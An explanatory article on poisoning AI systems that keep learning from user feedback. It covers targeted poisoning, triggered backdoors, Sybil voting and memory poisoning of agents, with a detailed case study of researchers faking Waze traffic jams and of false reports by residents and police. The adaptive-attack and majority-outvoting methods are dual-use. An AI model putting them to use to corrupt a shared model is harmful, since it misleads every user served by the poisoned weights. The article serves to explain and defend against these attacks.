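# Data poisoning of AI systems that keep learning from their users

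## How models learn from their users and how users can mislead them

Many AI systems keep learning from their users after release. The company behind a chatbot, a code editor or a phone keyboard records what people do with it and uses part of that record to repeatedly update the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. This exposes the model to data poisoning, in which an attacker supplies training data chosen to make the model behave as the attacker wants. To poison a model that trains once on a fixed collection, an attacker has to get data into that collection beforehand, whereas a model that learns from its users continually takes in data from strangers, who usually need only an account to contribute.

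Documented attacks go back a decade. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists early chatbots, email spam filters and malware classification services among the targets, and notes that the attackers relied on these systems being updated continuously after their first release.

### One turn of the loop

A user might ask a home-repair chatbot which sealant to use around a bath, then press the thumbs-up button on its answer. The company stores the question, the answer and the vote, and trains the model on them together with many thousands of others. It then tests the result and releases it as a new checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights. Everyone who asks about sealant after that gets an answer from weights that this one vote helped to set.

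Companies differ in how often they update models that learn from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the chatbot model GPT-4o in about a year. Cursor, which makes a code editor, can release an improved version of its coding model every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

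An ordinary user controls some steps more than others. The user writes the question and has full control over the reaction to the answer. The model writes the answer, though the question can strongly influence it. Any user action that training treats as a judgement is a feedback signal. A vote is the plainest kind, but keeping a suggested code edit or complaining also counts. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains on the user's next message instead of votes. For example, if the user replies that a recommended sealant will not stick to acrylic, the model can give a better answer with that message in its input. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the better answer without the message.

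Users also have some control over which conversations OpenAI may train on. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, OpenAI still receives the entire conversation as part of the feedback and may train on it.

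The company then has to work out what each reaction meant, and honest users can mislead it even without an attacker. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested small language models that worked by day for simulated users and were retrained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. One judge, a separate model that saw the users' reactions but not the results, mistook polite resignation for success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had done the job. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Across 97 two-week runs on a shopping task, models trained on a larger share of failures tended to end up worse (rank correlation −0.81). The models were tiny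 and the users were simulated, so the figures won't carry over to a commercial chatbot. The mechanism probably will, because users' reactions can't reflect what the users don't know.

Developers then commonly train chatbots with preference tuning, which makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. In the version OpenAI describes, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the model is updated according to the ratings. Users' votes can be one of the signals. Other methods learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, or from a yes or no on each answer. Users influence this step only through the examples they have already submitted, and they cannot see how heavily those examples count.

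The company tests the candidate model before release. OpenAI lists automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert staff, safety checks, and a trial in which a small number of users get the new model. The trial's measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so part of the testing relies on the same kind of evidence as the training, from the same population. A mistake that many voters share could therefore get through both training and testing. After release, users react to the new model's answers, and the cycle repeats from that model.

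### Memory, lookup and weights

A chatbot can use information from its users without any change to its weights, though people often call this learning. A chatbot with a memory feature stores a note, for example that a user rents and cannot drill into the walls, and adds it to the model's input the next time that user writes. A system with document lookup (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) searches a store of text for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. Either way, the same weights process a longer input. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that a model may improve its answer while a user's correction is in the conversation, but that the improvement is lost once the correction is no longer there.

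Where a system stores what it learns affects how many users harmful material can reach and how easily it can be removed. A note in memory affects the user it belongs to, a stored document affects users whose questions retrieve it, and an update to the shared weights can affect everyone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

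Attackers also plant false facts or instructions in the notes an AI agent stores, and the agent may act on them weeks later. O'Flaherty (2026) describes this attack, called memory poisoning, in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* It doesn't change the model's weights, so it is not poisoning of a model that learns from its users.

A model can learn from its users through two kinds of weight update. Usually, the company collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it and releases it. In what researchers call continual learning, the weights change while the model is serving people, with no separate release. The longer the gap between a user's contribution and its effect on the model, the more time the company has to inspect the data before anyone uses the updated model.

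### Kinds of attack

Suppose a sealant maker tries to corrupt the home-repair chatbot. The crudest method is an untargeted attack, which makes the model worse at everything. The company could, for instance, vote up nonsense and vote down good advice on every subject. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that it usually shows up in ordinary performance metrics.

Targeted poisoning is more useful to a seller. It changes a model's behaviour on chosen subjects and leaves its general performance intact, so tests of overall quality don't detect it. For example, a chatbot might start recommending the seller's sealant for every bathroom while its advice on wiring and paint stays as good as before.

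A backdoor is narrower still, because the poisoned behaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, the chatbot might push the sealant only on people who mention a particular discount code. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) includes triggers that are a concept or a sentence structure rather than a fixed string, as well as attacks that rely on whatever people type anyway. If the trigger is as common as a brand name, a backdoor is hard to tell from targeted poisoning, and researchers do not use the terms consistently.

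One account carries little weight, so the sealant maker may open four hundred and vote from all of them. This is a Sybil attack, in which one person controls many identities that the system counts as separate contributors. The name comes from work on peer-to-peer networks, where a computer relies on several others at once to guard against a faulty one. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that this safeguard fails when one participant can pose as many, and that without a central authority such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. A chatbot company is a kind of central authority because it issues the accounts, but an account that requires only an email address does not establish that a separate person is behind it.

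An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to pass it. If the company discards accounts that vote only on sealant, the attacker's accounts also cast sensible votes on wiring and paint. Testing a defence only against a naive attacker can make it look much more effective than it is. NIST cites work by Tramèr and colleagues that circumvented 13 published defences by designing attacks specifically for them. Those defences were meant to stop doctored inputs, a different attack aimed at finished models.

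### What an attacker controls

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) represents each training record as a triple (*x*, *y*, *f*), where *x* is the prompt, *y* the model's answer and *f* the feedback. Attackers differ in how much of the triple they can choose.

An attacker who can only vote sets only *f*. For example, a person whom the company asks to compare answers it has picked can mislabel them, which NIST calls label flipping, but has to wait for a useful answer to turn up. A rater who never sees a question about sealant can therefore do very little to promote it.

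An attacker who can only write prompts and vote on responses controls the prompt *x* and the feedback *f*, while the model still produces the response *y*. Any chatbot user whose conversations go into training is in this position. The attacker can still influence *y*, because a well-chosen prompt can lead the model to write the very text the attacker wants to reward. Hillel and colleagues showed that prompts and votes are enough to plant false claims in a language model.

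An attacker who controls whole training examples sets the prompt, the answer and the verdict on that answer. Earlier studies of poisoned preference data typically assumed that the attacker controlled at least the prompt and the answer. At a chatbot company, controlling whole examples takes privileged access, which an employee, a contractor or the supplier of a ready-made dataset might have. In other products, ordinary users may have this control. For example, a programmer who rewrites a suggested edit before keeping it supplies both the text and the verdict if the company trains on the final version.

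Some cases fall outside this ordering. Anyone can submit a file to a malware-scanning service, but antivirus software or some other outside method decides its label, so the attacker controls the file's content but not its label. NIST calls this clean-label poisoning. Some phone keyboards use federated learning, in which each phone trains on its own data and sends back a change to the weights instead of the data. Whoever controls the phone can tamper with that change directly, which NIST classifies separately as model poisoning.

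### Four kinds of defence

The choice of defence depends on the attacker. A cap on votes per account hampers a lone voter but not a contractor who delivers a finished dataset. The choice also depends on timing, and the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between methods that remove suspicious samples before training, methods that limit their effect during training, and methods that examine the finished model.

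Provenance is a record of which account, device or other source each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. It lets a company trace a bad contribution to its source and find whatever else that source sent, but it does not establish that a contribution is true.

Robust aggregation limits how far a minority of false contributions can move the combined result. If four phones on one road report speeds of 48, 50, 51 and 52 km/h and a fifth falsely reports 0, the average is about 40 km/h, while the median is 50. This protection works only while false reports are in the minority, and an attacker can make them the majority through a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many users.

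Anomaly detection flags contributions or contributors that look abnormal, such as a hundred accounts that appeared on the same day and all praise the same sealant. It requires a baseline of normal behaviour, and when a model learns from its users, that baseline generally comes from users too.

An independent check compares contributions with evidence that the suspected contributors cannot influence. For the chatbot, that evidence could be a laboratory test of the sealant or a set of expert answers that never passes through the voting system.

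### Why traffic maps are a useful comparison

Crowdsourced traffic maps had this problem before language models did. A navigation app collects positions and speeds from phones, along with accidents and closures that drivers report by hand. It has no practical way to verify each input as it arrives. The app uses this data to estimate how fast traffic is moving on every road, then uses that estimate to route all its drivers, including those who contributed nothing. A chatbot company does something similar with votes and kept edits. A kept edit is a by-product of use, like a phone's speed, while a vote is a deliberate statement, like an accident report.

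In both settings, false input can also make its own correction less likely. When a map shows a false traffic jam, drivers take other routes, leaving fewer phones on the clear road to provide data showing that traffic is moving. When a coding assistant has learned to repeat an error, each user who accepts the suggestion without noticing the error reinforces it.

Defences are easier to judge on traffic maps than on chatbots, because someone can go and check whether a street has a queue, while it is often much harder to settle whether an answer deserved its thumbs-up. Researchers have also had more than a decade to test attacks on such maps, including by adding fake vehicles to the navigation app Waze.

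## Waze and the fake vehicles

Waze had more than 50 million users when Google bought it in June 2013. Researchers at the Technion in Haifa, and then at the University of California, Santa Barbara, fed Waze false positions, speeds and hazard reports. They worked on the live service, so their results apply to a real product, but they limited their experiments out of concern for real drivers.

### Fifteen cars on a campus

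The project began in a traffic jam in the summer of 2013, according to Gravé-Lazi's *Technion students find way to hack Waze, create fake traffic jams*. Nimrod Partush, a doctoral student, was stuck with his adviser, Eran Yahav, and remarked that if they had made Waze report a jam on the coastal road before they set off, it would have sent everyone else to Route 4 and left the coastal road clear for them. Two software engineering students, Meital Ben Sinai and Shir Yadid, took on the idea as an academic project, and the Technion announced their success in March 2014.

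Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues (2014), in *Exploiting Social Navigation*, describe a Sybil attack using invented drivers. They ran the ordinary Waze app on software that imitates a phone and gave it false positions. Registration required a correctly formatted email address, but Waze did not check that the address existed. Deleting an account did require a test to show that the user was human. The project used several dozen fake users at each stage and thousands in all, according to Hayadan's *Female students at the Technion carried out a cyber attack on "Waze"*.

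Waze told users that reaching higher levels would give their reports more influence. The team therefore had its fake cars drive around the campus at average speeds for several hours before the attack. A reputation system like this one rewards time spent behaving normally, which takes effort for a person but almost none for a program.

Faking a traffic jam was harder than creating the fake cars. The students first parked groups of 5, 10 and 15 cars on the target road, but nothing appeared on the map. They suspected that Waze treated the cars as drivers who had opened the app but not yet set off, which is common. Next they sent cars through at falling speeds, down to 2 km/h, with short stops. That failed too, because traffic on the campus was always slow and Waze seemed to measure congestion against a road's usual speed. The attack worked when the cars first drove the route at 70 km/h for 20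 minutes, which gave Waze a faster normal speed for comparison, and then slowed down.

The successful version used 15 cars. Waze showed a traffic jam with an average speed of 8 km/h, which stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the cars stopped driving. The app also changed its recommended route across the campus from a 1.5 km, three-minute drive to a 1.6 km, four-minute drive.

The students staggered the fake cars' start times and gave each car a different movement pattern so that they would appear to have human drivers. The jam still appeared when the students removed these variations. They concluded that Waze was making no visible effort to distinguish people from programs. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well anomaly detection would have worked on Waze, since Waze apparently had none.

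The Technion's announcement went somewhat further than the paper, describing a jam that lasted for hours and caused motorists to leave their planned routes. The duration is plausible, because a false jam lasts for as long as fake cars sustain it. Ben Sinai and colleagues document a changed route recommendation and write that the attack could divert real users, but they give no count of drivers who were diverted.

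The researchers chose the campus because it was small and fairly closed off, so few outsiders would be affected. But they also wanted real Waze users nearby to make the result credible, so some of those users may have seen the false jam. They did not try faking road closures because they considered the risk to drivers too great. In the slides for their 2015 talk, *Exploiting Social Navigation*, Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues reproduce a complaint that the experiment was no different from physically blocking a major road. The team told Waze about the attack two months before publishing it, according to the same slides.

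### One car on an empty road

The Santa Barbara group took much more care to avoid real drivers. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015; presented at MobiSys 2016) describes the precautions. The university's ethics board reviewed the plan and judged it exempt from further oversight. The group picked roads with very few Waze users, worked in the small hours, and continuously scanned the area for anyone else using the app. They also ran the jam tests in places with many alternative local roads, so that a false jam would not reroute somebody's long-distance trip.

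Much of the work took place on a remote road outside Baird, Texas, between 2 and 5 a.m. every night for two weeks, according to Splinter's *If you use Waze, hackers can stalk you*. The team called off two tests after spotting real drivers within ten miles. The scans could not detect people who had set the app to invisible, but Wang and colleagues argued that there would be few of them, since Waze cancelled that setting every time the app opened. Drivers not using Waze could pass through a false jam without noticing anything.

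On an empty road, a single slow virtual car was enough to make a jam. The speed below which Waze drew one depended on the type of road:

| Type of road | Speed limit | Waze showed a jam below |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 65 mph | 40 mph |
| Local road | 45 mph | 20 mph |
| Residential street | 25 mph | 15 mph |

These figures come from three roads in Texas. The team then repeated the test on 18 more roads in five other US states and British Columbia, and one car was enough every time.

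This seems to conflict with the campus experiment, where 15 slow cars at first had no effect. The results probably differed because of the speed Waze used as normal for each road. Waze uses the speed limit when it has no other data, according to *Where do speed estimates come from?*, a Wazeopedia page by Waze's volunteer community that draws on a company presentation. It may well have had no other data for a rural road at 4 a.m., so one car at 15 mph was far below the expected speed. The campus had a steady supply of drivers and a record of slow traffic, and the attackers had to change that record first.

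Waze's 50 million users gave no protection on the empty road because none of them was there to contradict the fake car. Protection depends on the number of honest contributors at the place under attack. The same may be true of a chatbot that learns from votes. An attacker voting on an obscure brand of sealant would compete only with the few other people who vote on that brand, however many people use the chatbot for other things.

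### How Waze combined conflicting speeds

On a busier road, real drivers would be reporting normal speeds at the same time. To find out how Waze handled conflicting speeds, Wang and colleagues sent two groups of virtual cars past the same point together, one slow and one fast, and read the resulting speed off the map. The graphs in their conference paper cover mixes from one slow car for every four fast ones to four slow cars for every fast one.

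The speeds on the map did not match a plain average. They leaned towards whichever group was larger, and the researchers found a formula that fitted them:

S = (S_major·N_major + S_avg·N_minor) / (N_slow + N_fast)

Here S is the speed Waze displays, S_major is the speed of the larger group, and S_avg is the mean speed of all the cars. N_major and N_minor are the numbers of cars in the larger and smaller groups, and N_slow and N_fast are the numbers of slow and fast cars. The formula is an average that counts each car in the smaller group at the overall mean speed instead of its own, which reduces that group's influence on the displayed speed.

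Suppose fake cars drive at 10 mph on a highway where real ones drive at 65, and Waze shows a jam below 40 mph. With six slow cars and four fast ones, the plain mean is (6 × 10 + 4 × 65) / 10 = 32 mph. The rule gives (10 × 6 + 32 × 4) / 10 = 18.8 mph, which is a severe jam. With four slow cars and six fast ones, the plain mean is 43 mph and the rule gives (65 × 6 + 43 × 4) / 10 = 56.2 mph, so the road looks clear. Changing two of the ten cars from fast to slow cuts the displayed speed by more than 37 mph.

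| Slow cars out of ten | Plain mean | Inferred rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.0 mph | 62.8 mph |
| 4 | 43.0 mph | 56.2 mph |
| 5 | 37.5 mph | no larger group |
| 6 | 32.0 mph | 18.8 mph |
| 8 | 21.0 mph | 12.2 mph |

A plain mean falls steadily as the share of slow cars rises, and drops below the 40 mph threshold once that share exceeds about 45%. Under the inferred rule, the estimate is still about 51 mph when slow cars make up just under half the total, but falls to about 24 mph as soon as they exceed half. The formula doesn't settle an exact tie, because neither group is larger.

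The inferred rule resists distortion for so long because a smaller group of cars moves its estimate less than it would move a plain mean. Let *q* be that group's share of all the cars. The group pulls a plain mean away from the larger group's speed by *q* times the difference between the two speeds, but it pulls the inferred rule's estimate by only *q*² times the difference. A fifth of the cars can therefore move the estimate only 4% of the way towards their own speed, and two-fifths can move it 16% of the way.

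This also stops the attacker from making up for a shortage of fake cars by driving them more slowly. Against a plain mean, fake cars that barely move can show a jam when they make up about 39% of the traffic. Against the inferred rule, the attacker needs a majority, because the estimate stays above 48 mph even when nearly stationary cars make up just under half the traffic.

Once fake cars are in the majority, the rule distorts the displayed speed more than a plain mean would, because it discounts the honest drivers. With six fake cars out of ten, it gives 18.8 mph, while a plain mean gives 32. By the same arithmetic, a majority of fast fake cars could hide a real jam. Whatever its designers intended, the rule was a form of robust aggregation, and like a median it failed once half the cars were fake.

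The difference between 45% and 50% is also small. If 100 real Waze users pass a point at 65 mph, an attacker whose fake cars report 10 mph needs 84 of them to show a jam under a plain mean and 101 under the inferred rule. Someone who can create cars with a program could easily add the extra 17. The rule offers much more protection against a handful of faulty phones, or against a few people who have pulled over with the app still open.

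### How far to trust the rule

Waze did not publish this rule. The researchers inferred it from tests, which leaves some uncertainty. Waze displayed a speed only when a road was congested, so even the fast cars in the main tests were slow, at 30 mph on the highway. In a second set of tests, the fast cars went 65 mph. When most of the cars were slow, Waze still showed a jam, and the formula still predicted its speed. But when most of the cars went 65 mph, the road looked clear and Waze showed no speed to check the formula against, so the 56.2 mph in the example is an extrapolation from the slower tests.

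The tests also used only two speeds at a time, with all the cars passing together. The formula does not cover real traffic, which has many speeds and arrives unevenly. Several calculations inside Waze could have produced the same readings.

Waze may also have changed its method since, and public descriptions of it do not mention a bonus for the majority. Wazeopedia describes a rolling average of recent speeds, usually over five minutes, which Waze combines with averages from past weeks. Waze gives the past averages more weight when traffic looks normal and relies more on live data when something irregular happens, such as a jam. If that is the whole method, the past averages may soften the effect of the first few false readings, but they would help less as the false jam grew.

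Waze's official documents describe the baseline in two ways. The 2023 specification for its traffic data feed compares the current average speed with the free-flow speed, which is the highest speed Waze has measured on that stretch of road. A Waze help page instead compares current traffic with the average for that time of day or week. Either baseline would fit the relative judgement that the Technion students encountered. The difference matters for security because a few fast fake cars could raise a maximum immediately but would take far longer to shift an average over many weeks.

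### Three slow cars against two normal ones

Wang and colleagues found that a false jam disappeared after 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove past. Once the combined speed returned to normal, Waze removed the jam within two to five minutes, so a few real drivers should be able to clear it quickly.

The team tested whether an attacker could prevent this. Every ten minutes, three virtual cars drove slowly through a stretch of road, and two others, representing honest drivers, passed at high speed. The jam stayed on the map for the full 50 minutes of the experiment.

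The inferred rule explains the result. The slow cars made up 60% of the traffic in each round, the same share as in the example with six slow cars and four fast ones, so the two normal cars never brought the estimate back up. The normal cars supplied correct data throughout, but Waze had no way to distinguish it from the false data.

The experiment favored the defenders in one respect, because the two normal cars kept driving the congested route. Waze would have sent real drivers on a detour once it estimated that the detour was faster.

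### A thousand cars on one server

The Technion method needed a full imitation phone for every fake car, and an ordinary laptop could run only about ten. Wang and colleagues replaced the imitation phones with small programs that sent Waze's servers the same messages as the app. This let them run 1,000 cars on one modest server, using 11% of its memory and 2% of its processing power. A single program could also register 1,000 accounts in a day.

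*Ghost Riders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the study, describes a trial of all 1,000 cars on a secluded highway in rural Texas. The cars drove at 15 mph, one behind another, and looped back every 15 minutes for an hour. The jam appeared five minutes after the start and stayed until the end.

This trial shows how little Waze was checking. All 1,000 cars reached its servers from one internet address, at night, on a road that normally had hardly any users, and Waze did not stop them. Ben Zhao, who led the research, told Splinter in 2016 that his team had been running experiments since the spring of 2014 without Waze blocking them. An earlier attack by Ben Sinai and colleagues came from a small number of fixed addresses. They thought a simple analysis of network traffic could have stopped it, though a skilled attacker could get round that by paying for several mobile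 connections. The 1,000-car trial does not show that so many cars can overwhelm real traffic, since one car could already create a jam on an empty road.

Neither team tried to use fake cars to override data from real drivers on a busy road, which would have been the most informative test and also the most harmful. Two results suggest that such an attack would work. Fake cars take few resources to create, and Waze appeared to follow the majority. If 300 real users pass a point in a few minutes, 301 fake ones should be enough under the inferred rule, and one server could supply them. That inference is reasonable, but Waze could have had safeguards that operate only in heavy traffic, and a test on an empty road would not have triggered them.

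Both attacks prompted changes at Waze, and Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence that uses records of phones meeting on the road.

### False reports and their spread to Google Maps

Faking an accident took even less work than faking a traffic jam. Wang and colleagues placed false reports at more than 50 locations on unoccupied roads, three times at each. They found that one virtual phone could report any kind of event anywhere on the map. A false event lasted about 30 minutes. Two consecutive "not there" replies from other users removed it if nobody thanked the reporter in between. An attacker with a few spare accounts could therefore keep a false report on the map by occasionally sending a thank-you.

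Waze still publishes a version of this rule. According to Waze's help page, each alert has a confidence score. Waze adds ten points for every comment or thumbs-up, subtracts ten for every "not there", divides the total by 20 and caps the result at 5. It removes an alert if two "not there" replies bring the score to −1 and the alert has no active comments or thumbs-ups. One thumbs-up from an accomplice would leave the score at −0.5, and the alert would no longer meet the condition for removal.

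With a removal threshold of two, two honest drivers can clear a false accident report within minutes, but two fake accounts can also delete a true one. Ben Sinai and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could search the map for genuine reports and dismiss them one after another. Raising the threshold would protect true reports but keep false ones on the map longer, and on a quiet road there might never be enough drivers to reach it. Waze limited how many reports each account could make in a short time, but the students could avoid the limit by logging in to another account.

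A false report usually does less damage than a false jam. Ben Sinai and colleagues found that reported obstacles did not change the routes Waze recommended, and according to Waze's help page, this is still true of incidents other than road closures. Drivers may avoid a road, though, when they see several hazards on it. In 2014, reporting a traffic jam by hand put a notice on the map but did not affect routes. According to Waze's 2023 specification, however, drivers' jam reports also influence how Waze identifies jams.

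However, some false reports on Waze also reached Google Maps. When Wang and colleagues reported invented accidents, construction work or objects on the road to Waze, Google Maps displayed them without verification, though it did not show a false traffic jam they had created. The reports appeared on Google Maps about two minutes later and lasted about as long as they did on Waze. Google Maps had more than a billion users, so an attacker who had fooled Waze could reach a much larger audience without sending Google Maps anything.

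The researchers did not establish why the fake jams stayed in Waze. Google Maps also collects speeds from phones, so it may have been estimating congestion from its own users and taking only written reports from Waze. If so, it had an independent check on traffic speed that the fake Waze cars could not influence, but no such check on accidents. A driver who saw the same accident in both apps might have taken that as confirmation, although both entries came from one fake report.

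Barzilay and Moore (2024) later announced, in *Stay informed on the go with new updates from Maps and Waze*, that Google Maps would show which of the two apps a report came from and let other drivers confirm it with a tap. By late November 2024, 9to5Google (2024) had found a police report in Google Maps credited to Waze. The label is a simple form of provenance, and a careful driver could use it to recognize that the matching reports in the two apps are really one. But it names only the app, so drivers can't tell whether the report came from someone who saw the accident or from a program on a server in another country.

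## False reports from residents and a cart of 99 phones

The researchers who attacked Waze could write programs that imitated its app, but most people with a grievance against a navigation app have only a phone and the app's report button. From 2014 onwards, residents and police officers reportedly used that button to mislead Waze, and in 2020 an artist published a performance in which he fooled Google Maps with a cart of real phones. Journalists recorded most of these cases, and what people tried to do is usually clearer than whether any driver changed route as a result.

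### Residents against shortcuts

In November 2014 the television station KTLA (2014) reported that residents of west Los Angeles were feeding Waze false information to make their streets look congested. Commuters were using those streets to avoid Interstate 405. The celebrity news site TMZ carried the story without specifics, and Gizmodo's reporter could not find a resident to confirm it for *Is It Really Possible To Trick Waze*. A month later Rogers (2014) interviewed angry residents for the Associated Press story *People finding their 'waze' to once-hidden streets*. None admitted filing a false report, though most said they had heard of someone who had.

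The traffic stayed as heavy as before. Rogers concluded that if anyone had tried to fool the app, they had failed. But there may never have been many false reports. Reporting accidents would also have been a poor way to divert cars, even if Waze had accepted every report, because reported obstacles did not change its routes when Ben Sinai and colleagues tested them that year.

Timothy Connor, a water engineer in Takoma Park, Maryland, did admit to sending Waze false reports. The Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again* describes his case, which dates from 2016. During nearby roadworks, traffic on his street rose by several hundred cars an hour, partly because Waze and other apps were sending drivers past his house instead of along the marked detour. Connor had read about the tactic being used in southern California. Whether or not residents there had really done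 it, he copied the idea, and every rush hour he reported a wreck, a speed trap or some other blockage on his street.

According to the article, Waze threw Connor off after two weeks. Connor said his reports "stopped showing up on the map", which could also mean that Waze kept his account and hid its reports. Either way, Waze seems to have acted against the contributor as well as against individual reports. Connor said the reports "didn't do much" while they still appeared. Traffic began to ease when the roadworks ended, but it remained three or four times heavier than before they started.

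The same article reports that Portland, Oregon, did divert through traffic by putting barrels on parts of a street it had redesigned for bicycles, and that navigation apps soon adjusted. The barrels changed how people drove, so data from real drivers would have supported the change on the map instead of contradicting it.

### Police officers and police alerts

Waze also shows where drivers have seen police, which police organisations have objected to. In February 2015 an NBC station in Miami reported that hundreds of officers had downloaded the app to fill it with false police locations. Naked Security looked into the claim in *Are Miami cops really flooding Waze with fake police sightings?* The station's reporter named a Miami police union official as his source and said the union had instructed officers to download the app. Naked Security asked the union whether it had also told officers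 to enter false data, but had received no answer when it last updated the story. The Miami Police Department called the reports false, and Waze said the number of police alerts in the city was normal.

So the union may well have urged officers to install Waze, but there is little evidence that officers corrupted its data. A normal number of alerts is evidence against a flood of false ones, but weaker evidence against a few officers dismissing true alerts, since that adds no reports.

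Surrey Police, in England, openly used a milder tactic. According to LBC's *Police accused of ‘lying’ and ‘creating phantom units’ on sat nav app* (2022), its traffic officers marked their own position on Waze as they drove, which left an alert on the map after the patrol had moved on. The force argued that this was "technically not false" because the officers had been there at the time. It had tested the tactic and found that it "works for around 10-20 minutes". The force said that drivers slowed down, but LBC reports no speed measurements.

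More recent incidents show attempts but no clear effects. Wilson's *Police Officer Opens Waze. Then He Changes The Warnings About Traffic Cops* (February 2026) describes a viral video in which an officer in a patrol car marks a police alert as no longer there. The video does not show that the alert disappeared for anyone else. Wang and colleagues had found that removing an alert took two consecutive "not there" replies, so under that rule the officer would have needed one colleague's help. Guessing Headlights' *Police Tried to Trick Waze Drivers with Fake Speed Trap Reports* repeats another site's account of police in Alexandria, New Hampshire, who allegedly posted a string of alerts along a highway. It does not establish whether other drivers saw them, and notes that Waze may show suspect reports only to the person who posted them.

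A complaint from Ohio suggests that Waze does not always act against persistent reporters. In the Waze forum thread *False police reports in entrance to Millville* (2022), a driver wrote that the same user posted two or three false police alerts on one road every morning. The driver marked them "not there", but wrote again two years later that the user was still doing it. Waze had stopped Connor within two weeks for a similar pattern. The complaint is only one driver's account, though, and some of the alerts may have been true when the user posted them.

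### The next ten drivers

Waze responded to these stories by saying that other drivers soon cancel a false report. Its spokeswoman, Julie Mossler, told Rogers that "the next 10 people" to drive down the street with Waze running would negate it. Geoawesomeness' *Local community in LA use Waze to report fake traffic jams* quotes her as saying 50, so the number was probably not a setting in the software. She also told Gizmodo that Waze trusts long-standing users more than newcomers and treats a phone that isn't moving with the traffic as parked.

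Drivers can cancel a report by tapping "not there" or simply by driving past. In MyNorthwest's *Can Seattleites reporting phony accidents fool Google Maps?* (2020), a Waze spokesperson explained that if cars are doing 30 miles an hour, the road is obviously open. Driving past takes no effort, but a car's speed is evidence only about things that slow cars down, so it can refute a report of a traffic jam but not one of a police car parked behind a hedge. A false police alert therefore stays until it expires or enough drivers tap "not there", which may be why Surrey's alerts lasted long enough to be useful.

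Mossler's argument is a good one for traffic jams on busy roads. Connor once counted a vehicle every two seconds on his street. If one driver in ten had Waze open, ten Waze users would have passed his house in under three and a half minutes. An attacker would have had to outnumber them to keep a false jam on the map. On the empty Texas road that Wang and colleagues used, there were no other drivers to cancel a false jam.

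The argument also assumes that drivers keep using the road. After the security writer Schneier (2016) quoted Waze's claim in *Waze Data Poisoning*, a reader objected that Waze would route drivers around a false closure or slowdown, leaving nobody to report that the road was clear. The objection is serious for false jams and closures, which divert drivers, but weak for accident reports that leave routes unchanged. Residents would still drive down their own street, but those who made the false report would hardly want to correct it.

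The residents' failures are weak evidence that self-correction works. In Los Angeles, nobody confirmed that there were any false reports. Connor's street had plenty of passing drivers who could contradict his reports, but if reported obstacles still didn't affect routes in 2016, his reports wouldn't have diverted cars even if nobody had contradicted them.

Waze's other two reasons apply to a person sitting at home with a phone, but not to software. The Technion students' fake cars kept moving and had already built up a driving record. The Technion announced that attack nine months before Mossler told Rogers that nobody could outsmart the app.

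### False jams in a simulated city

*On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos, 2025) uses a simulation to test how well drivers correct a falsified traffic map, since diverting thousands of real drivers would be unethical. The simulation adds a navigation service to an existing traffic model of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 187,500 vehicles over 24 hours. Half the vehicles use the service. Its server averages the speeds that users reported on each road over the past five minutes and recommends the fastest route. The server cannot filter out fake vehicles.

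They first tried to divert a single driver. On each of three roads with no other users, one fake vehicle diverted the driver if it went slowly enough, and adding more made no difference. Where real users were driving, the attack took four fake vehicles for one road, six for two and twelve for three. Real drivers did make the attack harder, as Waze argued, though some of the increase in fake vehicles came from attacking more roads at once.

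The group then ran 54 attacks on larger numbers of drivers, varying the roads, the time of day and the duration. On average, drivers who avoided the attacked roads took 20% longer on the part of the journey that changed. Drivers who used the attacked roads anyway showed no clear change. In one set of morning attacks, the diverted drivers lost less time to slow traffic than they would have without the attack.

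The paper's summary puts the fake vehicles at 3% of the service's users, but on the attacked roads they made up 76% of users on average. A rule that favours the majority, like the one Wang and colleagues inferred for Waze, would therefore not have stopped a typical attack. An attacker needs few fake vehicles to gain a local majority because the service's honest users are spread across a whole city.

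The simulation also supports the objection from Schneier's reader. In every experiment during the morning rush hour, most of the affected drivers left the attacked roads. Söderhäll and colleagues point out that an attacker who has driven real users away can keep the false jam going with fewer fake vehicles. In one hour-long evening attack, 302 fewer users entered one of the roads, while 110 more entered another. The detour can then become congested, and the service will correctly report that real jam alongside the false one.

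The size of these effects depends on Ingolstadt's roads and on the simplified service in the simulation. Waze and Google Maps both use data from past weeks, which might have reduced the effect of a sudden false slowdown, but the simulated server had none. The researchers also chose several of the roads because many of the city's shortest routes ran through them. An attacker could find such roads on a public map, but a false jam on a randomly chosen street would probably matter less.

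### A handcart in Berlin

At a May Day demonstration, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert noticed that Google Maps showed heavy traffic where there were no cars, only people walking with phones in their pockets, according to an interview with Android Authority. He wondered whether he could get the same result with the phones alone. In *Google Maps Hacks* (Weckert, 2020), a man pulls 99 second-hand smartphones through Berlin in a handcart, and the street behind him turns from green to red on the map.

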